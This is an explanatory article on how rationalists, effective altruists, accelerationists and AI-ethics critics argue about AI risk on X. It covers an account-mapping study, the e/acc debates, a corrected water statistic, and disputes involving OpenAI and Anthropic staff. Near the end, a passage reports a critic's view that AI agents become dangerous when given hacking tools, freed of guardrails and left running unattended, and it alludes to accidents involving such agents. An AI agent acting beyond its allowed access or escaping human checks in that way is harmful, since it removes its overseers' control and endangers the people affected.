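# Rationalist and effective-altruist debate about AI risk on Twitter/X

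## Who takes part, and how the debate moved to Twitter/X

The debate about AI risk on X, formerly Twitter, is about the danger that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Participants argue over how likely that is, how soon it could happen, and how AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should behave. Many regular participants come from two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists gathered around the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) to practise clearer reasoning, and took up AI risk many years before ChatGPT. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and part of the movement funds and staffs work on AI risk. AI company staff, journalists and officials read the same posts, as do effective accelerationists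 (e/acc), who want AI developed as fast as possible, and AI-ethics critics, who prioritise present harms such as bias.

### From long posts to short ones

Both communities developed around very long texts. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, launched the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, using his essays from that blog as its first content. A psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. *Rational Magic*, Tara Isabella Burton's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis on the rationalists and their offshoots, describes a culture of big-name essayists and deadly serious commenters who closely critiqued each essay.

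X took over even though the forums survived, because some well-known members now post much of their thinking only there. Yudkowsky is the usual example. He is far more active on X than on LessWrong, the forum he founded, which annoys LessWrong readers who refuse to open an X account and follow him through mirror sites. LessWrong itself nearly emptied out, and by 2015 it had a fraction of its earlier activity, but a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and the activity came back.

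Reach partly explains the move. The news aggregator Digg counted 227,700 followers for Yudkowsky in June 2026, including leaders of AI companies. Those leaders are probably a bigger draw than the size of the audience. *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), a column from New York magazine's Intelligencer, describes an industry hooked on the platform from its chief executives down. According to the column, scientists argue there over whether ever larger models will keep improving, founders arrange deals in private messages, and rumours surface there before they reach the wider world. In September 2026 Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* made a similar observation, prompted by a thread on X in which the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Axios also notes that researchers and technology people were an influential part of Twitter long before Elon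 Musk bought it, and that he completed the purchase only about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The people running the AI race therefore already followed one another when it began.

X is not where most of the public is. Meta's rival service Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026 and X had 125 million, according to Similarweb figures cited by Axios. AI enthusiasts are a tiny subset of X's users. A writer who moves from LessWrong to X gains a larger audience, but the main benefit is that the audience is more influential.

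Writing norms also differ between the two sites. LessWrong readers expect substantive posts and may criticize weak ones harshly in the comments, while two-line replies are normal on X. People who use both tend to say that they reply on X for the onlookers, to correct the record or win them over, and that almost all of these replies would need rewriting for LessWrong. However, a long X post by Yudkowsky on universal basic income and poverty became a LessWrong post. Other forum members think writing on X isn't worthwhile. They argue that X shows each user the quarrels most likely to enrage that user, and that writers whose essays taught them something now mostly make them angry.

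One reason the debate stayed on X rather than moving to Bluesky, where many academics and journalists went after Musk's takeover, may be Bluesky users' hostility to AI and to worries about AI safety. For *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025), Niki Dupuis collected about 500,000 Bluesky posts and Matt Brooks about 70,000 from Truth Social, Donald Trump's network. OpenAI's GPT-5 then extracted claims about AI from 10,000 posts per platform. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed worries about AI safety. Dupuis found only hate for Yudkowsky there, while some people on Truth Social cited him in good faith. The numbers are shaky. A reader noticed that the article's text and chart disagreed about whether 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative" or only somewhat negative, and Dupuis replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory".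 Dupuis was more confident that Bluesky users said almost nothing positive about AI.

### A map of the accounts

Brooks's half of the study maps X. Brooks hand-picked about 50 accounts that seemed firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI, then used data on who follows whom to find more. To keep the graph from filling up with people who were merely popular, a language model read up to 1,000 posts from each account and scored how far they dealt with AI. Brooks also removed organisations and people with more than 300,000 followers. Brooks then collected about 400,000 recent posts from the top 740 or so remaining accounts, with at most 1,000 from each and none from before March 2023. The model summarised each account's views on AI, and the accounts were sorted into five groups based on those summaries.

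The ranking draws on PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. Each follow counts as a vote, and a vote carries more weight when it comes from an account that ranks high and follows few others. For example, suppose account A follows B and C, B follows C, and C follows A, and each starts with 30 points. In every round, each account gives all its points, in equal parts, to the accounts it follows. After one round A has 30 (all of C's), B has 15 (half of A's) and C has 45 (the other half of A's plus all of B's). After the second round the scores are 45, 15 and 30, and over further rounds they settle at 36, 18 and 36. A and B have one follower each, but A ends with twice B's score because C gives A all its points, while A splits its own between B and C.

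The standard formula adds a small fixed allowance for every account, which stops points from piling up in a closed circle:

score(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(j)/follows(j)

Here N is the number of accounts, the sum runs over every account j that follows i, follows(j) is how many accounts j follows, and d is usually 0.85. With the allowance, the three accounts hold shares of about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40, almost the same as in the simple version.

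The five groups are listed below under the names Brooks and Dupuis use. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, and p(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

| Group | Core view | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years off and could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can manage it | Tests for dangerous capabilities, government safety institutes, outside audits |
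| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default | An international moratorium, tracking of AI chips, protest |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Scaling works, and safety is an engineering problem to solve along the way | Huge data centres, fast release, competition on benchmarks |
| Open Source Democratizers | The danger lies in a few closed companies holding all the power | Openly released models, rules for uses rather than for the technology |
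| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models will not become AGI, and present harms deserve the attention | Adversarial testing, other model designs, accountability for current systems |

I worry less about the seed than I might in a census, but it matters a good deal for anything called "authority".

PageRank measures an account's standing among the accounts already in the graph. If the example included a fourth account with a million followers, but A, B and C did not follow it, it would receive only the fixed allowance. Brooks published on the EA Forum and chose the first 50 accounts by personal judgement of their quality, so the map probably reflects that community's view of the discussion. Any count of the members of the five groups would have the same bias.

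The ceiling of 300,000 followers excludes the most-followed accounts, including that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has millions of followers. A similar ranking that started from six accounts and had no such ceiling put Altman first. Yudkowsky is below the ceiling, according to Digg's figure. Because the map includes the best-known pessimist but not the best-known executive, it will make the worried camps look more central than they are in an ordinary feed.

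The summaries are even less reliable. A model wrote the one-line statements of belief, and people on X may never have posted them. Much of X is ironic, and in the Bluesky half of the study GPT-5 sometimes took sarcastic posts literally. The cap of 1,000 posts also covers a few weeks for a compulsive poster but more than two years for a quiet one, so the model compares one person's passing mood with another's long-term views.

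With those cautions, the groups are useful for placing people by their stated views, even if the software put some of them in other groups. Yudkowsky belongs with the High P(doom)ers. Bardoonii (2026), in *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, searched 392 podcast episodes for P(doom) estimates and found him mocking people who accept his arguments but give a lower number. He said they "enact the ritual of the young optimistic scientist". Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave 90 to 99% in the same collection.

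Some participants fit more than one group. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest of AI news, is close to Yudkowsky in holding that AI companies must find ways to cooperate and slow down, but like the first group, he spends most of his time reading safety documents and judging what each new model is good for. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and led the scenario *AI 2027*. His alarming forecasts would fit the second group, but his method of detailed forecasting to inform policy would fit the first. Kelsey Piper, a journalist with roots in effective altruism, fits the first group best, though many of her arguments concern everyday matters such as software that detects AI-written prose. Among AI company staff, Altman posts constantly on X, teasing products and needling competitors, and is a natural Frontier Capability Maximizer. Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who spent years at Meta,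 fits two groups because he defends open models and doubts that language models lead to general intelligence.

### TPOT and the people who probe models

TPOT, or "this part of Twitter", is a loose set of accounts that grew partly out of the rationalist community. Its members share a style rather than a position on AI, so sorting participants by their views misses the group. Know Your Meme describes it as a decentralised network of people who follow one another, many of them former rationalists or effective altruists.

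Accounts differ on how postrationalism began. In Berkeley, around 2014 and 2015, a few rationalists formed a reading group because friends who had taken courses in applied rationality did not seem to be getting any better at life. They read about improvised theatre, Zen as taught through tennis, and developmental psychology. The word "postrationalist" was already in use in 2014, when Scott Alexander put it on a map of the rationalist blogs. Venkatesh Rao, whose blog Ribbonfarm was important to the scene, describes how it developed on Twitter in the preface to a collection of his posts. He writes that the writer Sarah Perry set off "postrat twitter", and that TPOT emerged towards 2018, partly as its descendant. He adds that people wrote Ribbonfarm into the founding myth afterwards, and calls himself a sort of distant uncle.

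Burton writes that TPOT kept a fondness for obscure jargon, a willingness to discuss nearly anything, and contempt for what members see as "woke" limits on debate from the communities it grew out of. But its members think reasoning leaves things out, so they take up meditation, ritual and Tarot, and treat intuition as a source of knowledge. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that his years there felt like a "vitamin deficiency". People who share this view see the drive to reduce AI risk as one example of a worthy, measurable goal that crowds out the rest of life.

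The overlap with AI companies is clearest around people who explore how language models behave without a task. The best known is Janus, a pseudonymous account (@repligate) whose 2022 LessWrong essay on "simulators" treated language models as systems that play characters. TPOT has no membership list, so whether Janus belongs to it is a matter of opinion. AI company staff do read this material. Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic had both seen online transcripts in which copies of the company's model Claude, talking to each other, drifted into something like religious bliss. In *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview, they say they assumed special prompting had caused this until their own experiments produced the same result with hardly any prompting. Bowman also wrote prompts in the style of the darker, prophetic transcripts circulating online and got almost none of the behaviour those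 transcripts showed.

This is good evidence that two Anthropic researchers paid attention, and the interviewer recalled that Bowman had traded messages with Janus. It is only anecdotal evidence of anything wider. When another interviewer joked that half of Anthropic's staff had been going on meditation retreats, Bowman attributed the resemblance to meditative states mostly to coincidence. It is not known how many AI company employees read TPOT or belong to it. Brooks's graph cannot show this, because an account that posts mainly about meditation would score low on relevance to AI.

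### How a post becomes a record

Arguments on X usually drop out of view within a day or so, but the academic paper *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) preserves one from April 2024. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development, asked on X what Janus was doing with Claude and what it implied about the model's abilities. Janus answered that those abilities went beyond every familiar category. One onlooker called Janus's work entertainment, another called it "not quite 'science'", and Roko Mijic, known for a notorious LessWrong thought experiment, called it "engagement farming". Elmore complained of obfuscation, argued with Janus at length, and ended by saying that she had come to like Janus a lot. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan described the work in five points, which included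 studying "an exotic mind-like artefact", making performance art and having fun, and Janus endorsed all five.

Anthropologists have studied few of these threads. Mowshowitz covers far more of them in his digest, which appears on Substack and LessWrong. He quotes a post under its author's name, responds to it, and places it under a standing heading. The contents list of *AI #168* includes "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" for fakes and bots, and "They Took Our Jobs" for employment. Both headings were still in use in September 2026, so a reader can follow one subject back through the issues. That month he quoted two sentences by Raymond Arnold, a longtime LessWrong developer, who could no longer take it for granted that the latest models were safe to use. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary chat was plainly safe, and that he would be nervous only about giving high-stakes work to OpenAI's new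 model, Astra.

The debate over Janus moved in the same way. In one of his roundups, Mowshowitz objected that the Janus view makes human control of highly capable AI both immoral to attempt and doomed to fail, and said he could not see why the alternative would turn out well. A LessWrong commenter tried to supply the missing explanation, saying that Janus and like-minded explorers think a model has an underlying individuality, or a whole population of characters, before a company trains it into an assistant. Another commenter asked why, if these people understood models so well, no programmers or artists among them were getting better work out of the models than anyone else. The commenter added that all they ever seemed to produce was a model saying something weird.

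That question is harder than any that people asked Janus in the original thread, and it came from the kind of reader X tends to lose. The archive is still biased, because one man chooses what goes into it. The posts he leaves out stay on X, where an author can lock an account and hide years of argument from the public.

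## Disputes with accelerationists and with AI-ethics critics

People who warn about AI risk on X face opposition from accelerationists, who think the warnings will delay something wonderful, and from AI-ethics critics, who think the warnings are a fantasy that suits the AI companies. The pseudonymous account Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet in May 2022. The two groups of opponents also dislike each other. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and one of the best-known AI-ethics critics, called effective accelerationism's supporters "absolutely bonkers".

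### The accelerationist case

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose name plays on effective altruism, bases its argument on physics. The biophysicist Jeremy England proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. He called this dissipative adaptation. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos treats evolution, intelligence and capitalism as later forms of the same process. On this view, a market is a kind of intelligence, the universe favours growth, and people ought to speed it up. Jezos has no special loyalty to biology and expects minds to leave biological bodies in order to spread to the stars.

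Jezos's case against central control does not depend on the physics. He argues that regulators rely on models too simple for a complicated society, that information degrades on its way up to them, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. He prefers competition because it keeps many experiments going, and cites Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness.

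Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 1% a year and half of firms growing at 5%. Average growth is 3% and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If the two rates are −5% and 11%, the average is still 3%, but the variance is 0.08², or 0.0064, and the average rises sixteen times as fast. Rules that make all firms alike remove this gain. Jezos therefore argues that a society that delays gives up huge benefits and eventually loses to one that adapts.

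Critics usually attack the step from what the universe does to what people should do. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms. The physics is also weaker than the slogan. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the principle, calls the idea "somewhat memetically sticky". The theorem behind it, due to the physicist Gavin Crooks, can be written as

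P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy a change produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A change with σ = 7 is about 1,100 times as likely to run forward as backward. But the formula compares a change with its own reversal. It does not by itself rank two different futures, and it gives no information about how fast either arrives.

A gap in Fisher's theorem that matters more to rationalists is that selection improves the average only if something survives to replace the failures. When a firm goes bankrupt, its competitors carry on, but Yudkowsky has argued for years that nobody gets a second attempt after building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Most rationalists also accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very capable AI could pursue almost any goal, including worthless ones.

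Accelerationists reply that worthless minds will lose out to valuable ones. Jezos writes that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are capable but unconscious, because conscious ones will outcompete them. Sympathisers add that markets would not wipe out humanity because doing so would destroy so much value. Neither side has much evidence on whether consciousness helps a machine compete. Even if Jezos is right, consciousness could survive without the people alive now.

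### From Beff Jezos to d/acc

Yudkowsky doubted there was anything to debate. He thought he and Jezos agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and that Jezos simply liked the outcome. Mowshowitz read Jezos the same way. LessWrong readers answered by quoting the passage about zombies, which is a factual prediction that Yudkowsky rejects, so they had a point. Mowshowitz also stressed that few of Jezos's followers went as far as he did. He cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed a future without humans.

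In December 2023 Forbes used voice-matching software to identify Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. Mowshowitz, who thinks Verdon's programme would probably kill everyone, condemned Forbes for naming him and said he had not seen anyone defend the decision. Scott Alexander, whose legal name The New York Times had planned to print in 2020, reacted most angrily. Verdon confirmed his identity, declared victory and began promoting his hardware start-up, Extropic.

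Verdon backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, then turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom he accused of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. In early 2024 he debated Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, in a nearly three-hour episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy pressed him on whether markets can handle very dangerous technologies without regulation, and Verdon returned to the dangers of heavy legislation and concentrated control.

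Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had offered a middle position a few days before the Forbes article. He called it d/acc, with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "differential". Buterin wants to accelerate technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and to be more careful with superintelligent AI. In notes on Buterin's essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) praised him for using market forces "without lionizing them" while taking safety and equity seriously. Buterin shares the accelerationists' fear of central control and the rationalists' fear of AI. The difficulty with his position is that many tools work for both attack and defence, such as an AI that finds flaws in software, which helps whoever runs it first.

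According to *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on LessWrong, e/acc had become much quieter by 2026. The essay reports hardly any mention of the movement on Twitter or technology podcasts, and describes the remaining accounts as arguing with each other over whose use of AI is superior. It suggests that e/acc faded because believing in AI no longer sets anyone apart. A commenter thought e/acc had faded because it won, getting the unregulated technology industry it wanted. The same commenter mentioned a recent debate between Buterin and Verdon, e/acc's founder, so Verdon at least was still active.

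All of this is the author's impression, unsupported by any count of posts or profiles. The author also dates Forbes's unmasking of Verdon to some time after the summer of 2024, but it happened the previous winter. A yearly count of profiles containing "e/acc" would be better evidence.

### Present harms and extinction

The AI-ethics critics object to the rationalists' influence as well as their forecasts. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru says Google fired her in 2020 for writing a paper about the dangers of large language models and for raising workplace discrimination. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres make related arguments. The critics argue that a company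 warning about superintelligence is also telling investors it can build one, and that politicians who worry about a future machine have less time for biased software, underpaid data workers and the few companies that own the technology.

In posts during the 2026 campaign against effective altruism, Gebru still called existential risks "fictional" and complained that the people promoting them were all over the UN and national governments.

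The usual reply is that a person can worry about both current harms and existential risk. The editors of Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, wrote that their AI issue was not "a distraction", and that they worried about everything from privacy and jobs to the end of life on earth. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the EA Forum, went further and described the critics as natural allies. The post argued that Gebru and her former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell deserved as much support as possible, because their dismissals showed what happens when a few firms hold unaccountable power. It also noted that Gebru had just tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority.

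Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which were the larger concern throughout. This is good evidence that the two concerns do not simply compete for the public's worry. It does not settle how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, where Gebru's complaint is most plausible.

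The claim that extinction talk serves AI companies fits their early years better than 2025, by which time such warnings may have become a nuisance to them. Fear of dangerous AI helped motivate the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a large effective altruist funder gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A company that profits from talk of doom should want more of it, but in February 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the biggest risk of all might be missing the economic opportunities, a remark collected in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025).

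### The TESCREAL label

Gebru and Torres group their opponents under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that hoped to transcend human limits through technology. In a Truthdig discussion, Torres said the acronym began as a convenience, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom alone had ties to several of the movements and spelling out such links for every person in a paper became unmanageable. Gebru said she was most interested in the link between eugenics and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

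The label is useful for tracing intellectual origins. Verdon and Yudkowsky both came out of a culture where people take mind uploading and space colonization seriously, and one observer described the e/acc quarrel as infighting among transhumanists.

The TESCREAL label is much less useful for predicting what people want. Globaia's account of the bundle, which draws on Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, lists the investor Peter Thiel and Yudkowsky together as figures of rationalism. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, but in 2025 he gave lectures casting Yudkowsky as an Antichrist figure, as Transformer noted. Yudkowsky wants AI development halted, and Thiel regards people who want that as a danger to civilisation, so a label that covers both men cannot explain a dispute over whether to build AI.

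Others object to the moral accusation implied by the acronym. According to Gebru, the AI researcher Joscha Bach complained that its users are in effect calling everyone they disagree with Hitler. That complaint is overstated, since a movement can inherit ideas from eugenicists without sharing their aims. But anyone who applies the acronym to a person still has to show that the person holds the objectionable idea.

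### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

In November 2025 the two camps argued over a checkable claim about a data centre's water use. The journalist Karen Hao had written in *Empire of AI*, a popular book critical of OpenAI, that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago could use over a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, the surrounding municipality. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington and had taught high school physics, argued in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (2025) that this was impossible.

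Hao's figure for the town's water use was 5,097,946 litres a year, which Masley calculated was about 0.16 litres per resident per day. An adult needs at least two litres a day just to drink, and the average Chilean uses about 180 litres of municipal water a day. Masley guessed that somebody had recorded cubic metres as litres, which would make the figure 1,000 times too low.

| | As first printed | As corrected |
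|---|---|---|
| Data centre, at the permitted maximum of 169 litres per second | 5.33 billion litres a year | 5.33 billion litres a year |
| Residents of Cerrillos, 2019 | 5.1 million litres | 5.1 billion litres |
| Data centre divided by residents | 1,045 | 1.045 |

Hao replied in the comments under Masley's post that the figure came from the local water agency, through a freedom of information request. She said it had looked strange to her too, so her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it had mixed up its units, but the agency never replied. Chilean journalists and organisations then vouched for the number, and she printed it. Masley pointed out that the table she sent him gave no units, and that its figure was close to a tenth of the whole water system's total in cubic metres, about the share he expected for Cerrillos.

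The collaborator confirmed the error. Hao acknowledged it in a thread on X, where she thanked Masley, and published the corrected text on 17 December (Hao, 2025). She blamed a government document that used the word "litros", but accepted that a sense check would have caught the mistake. She also changed her statement that AI would "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers had estimated how much water would be withdrawn, and expected only about 9% of it to evaporate.

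Masley and Hao still disagree about how much water the data centre would have used. Masley thinks it would have used about 0.22 times as much as the town, because Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon used only about a fifth of a similar maximum. His claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines a factor of 1,000 from the error in units, which is certain, with a factor of 4.5 from this estimate, which rests on one site in another country. Masley also made an arithmetic error, converting 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year instead of 1.387 billion. Hao kept the maximum and the words "could use". She argued that no discount from the maximum has strong scientific support and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more water for three data centres.

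Gebru treated the affair as trivial. Blockchain.News' *AI Ethics Debate* (2025) summarises a post of 17 November in which she described an effective altruist finding a typo in the units of a seminal book. The site only paraphrases her, so her tone is uncertain. "Typo" understates a mistake that changed the chapter's most striking comparison. Transformer reports that she also picked a fight with Masley on X, blocked him and continued to disparage him on Bluesky. It was equally critical of his supporters, saying that some seemed to enjoy belittling women of colour more than correcting errors.

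Masley thought the episode showed how uncritically people read about AI and water. In WIRED (2025), the journalist Molly Taft accepted the correction but noted that a single building requesting more water than a town's entire population uses was still "nothing to sneeze at" during a long drought. One of Masley's readers found the true ratio more worrying than the false one, reasoning that a supply able to provide a thousand times what residents need is unlikely to run short because of them, but a supply that must suddenly double might run short.

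The experts WIRED interviewed did not fully support either side. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell, saw no national water crisis in the near term but expected big problems in places already short of water. Masley's favourite comparisons, with golf courses and other industries that use a lot of water, are accurate but do not address those local shortages. In a 2026 thread, Bender called this kind of comparison "whataboutism". She is right if someone uses it to dismiss a particular town's shortage, but it is a fair answer to someone who thinks a single ChatGPT query is an environmental outrage.

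### What the format does to an argument

The useful part of the exchange between Masley and Hao took place in a long blog post, its comments and an email with a document attached, while the announcement and the fighting were on X. A quote post shows an opponent's sentence to the poster's own followers, who are the least likely to notice what is missing from it. Labels make omissions even easier to miss, because a reader who knows the opponent's label can skip the argument. Studio Dirt found that by 2023 technology people on Twitter were sorting each other into e/acc, doomers, "decels" and "safetycels", labels that one user called "pronouns for tech people".

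Social media measurably rewards hostility, at least in party politics. In 2021, Steve Rathje and colleagues analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, and found that each additional word about the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Nobody appears to have repeated the study for arguments about AI, so the belief that X has made them nastier rests on participants' impressions.

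Some LessWrong users concluded that their side should leave Twitter. One wrote that meaningful exchange there is impossible because the site produces badly reasoned, emotional replies that opponents later use against better arguments. On the EA Forum, a user advised ignoring e/acc, saying its arguments were unusually bad and its political power was small. Someone replied that the heads of the software company Notion and the start-up investor Y Combinator had just adopted the e/acc label, and that people who never meet a counterargument are easier to recruit.

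Those who would stay want stricter norms for arguing. One LessWrong user proposed that people correct a bad argument against an opponent whenever they would correct the same argument against a friend. This rule is hard to follow on Twitter, where the correction annoys one's own followers and the opponent may never see it. Masley came close to following it when he added a note to the top of his post commending Hao for being direct and fixing both errors, though he left the post's harsh title in place.

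Yudkowsky is the hard case for advocates of civility. He shows contempt for people who accept his arguments but give lower odds of disaster, some of whom are potential allies, and critics on his own side think this drives them off. The defence is that a person who expects everyone to die should not have to sound relaxed about it. Bender similarly defends blunt speech about AI's present harms, and says that complaints about tone usually mean "This makes me uncomfortable".

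A LessWrong commenter who wanted only calm, polished spokespeople cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television and the public stops listening. Another user voted the comment down for treating fiction as evidence and suggested looking for real cases.

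## How posts reach AI companies

Employees who leave an AI company over safety, and outsiders who object to its conduct, often complain publicly. Colleagues confirm or dispute the complaint, journalists follow it up, and an executive replies, usually on X. These complaints have led to a policy change at least once, at OpenAI in 2024, but more often they have produced only a reply.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

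The 2024 affair began on LessWrong, where Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI that April, wrote that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He added in a comment that he had taken on no new obligations when he left, and that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

On 17 May Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement he had refused to sign. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Sam Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he had not known about the clause, that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and that his staff had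 been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

Piper then obtained the documents, and on 22 May she reported that Altman's signature was on the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity. Those papers contained the power he said he had not known about. Within about two days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

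If Altman was right about the paperwork, some change was coming anyway, but that makes the general release harder to explain. His post on 18 May offered help only to former employees who contacted him. Less than a week later, after Piper's second article, OpenAI released nearly everyone, probably because of her reporting. Altman replied on X, but the evidence that embarrassed him came from leaked documents.

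### The subpoena to Encode

On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin wrote in a thread that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. The subpoena was formally part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, but Calvin said the company was using the case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

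Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, took Calvin's side, writing on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered with a thread. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, said that its funding was not fully public, and argued that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was backing it. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

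Kwon's answer explains why OpenAI would ask about Musk's money, but it doesn't explain well why the company requested messages about a state bill. Kwon defended the subpoena and did not withdraw it, and Calvin said he had handed over no documents. The San Francisco Standard had reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics a month earlier, but the thread made the story much better known.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

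Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

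The pseudonymous blogger paddo quotes more of the thread in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" while choosing sensible-sounding words for the press, and that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Nearly all of this was testimony about what people inside the companies believe. Coxon disclosed no hidden accident or broken rule. He said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would start cutting corners under pressure. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to inflate the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI.

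Forlini (2026) objected in Fortune that Coxon never said what people should do. Coxon did suggest the temporary ban, but in seven short posts he didn't explain who would impose it or how anyone would check that rivals were obeying it.

### Hubinger's number

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied by the next morning. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

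The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* goes too far in treating Hubinger's reply as the first honest statement of its kind from someone senior at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's claim was narrower and more startling because he referred specifically to everyone dying within ten years.

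Nolan compares his figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. The numbers are similar, but the survey set no deadline and also counted outcomes in which people survive without control over their future. Hubinger's estimate, a personal judgement about something that has never happened, was much more pessimistic than those respondents' estimates.

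In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport answered that Hubinger was really describing one kind of software, the AI agent, in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Newport thinks agents become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, and leave them running for days with few checks. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building such agents with almost no loss of revenue. His description fits that summer's accidents well, but his claim about revenue is doubtful, because agents that can work unattended for hours are a large part of what customers now pay for.

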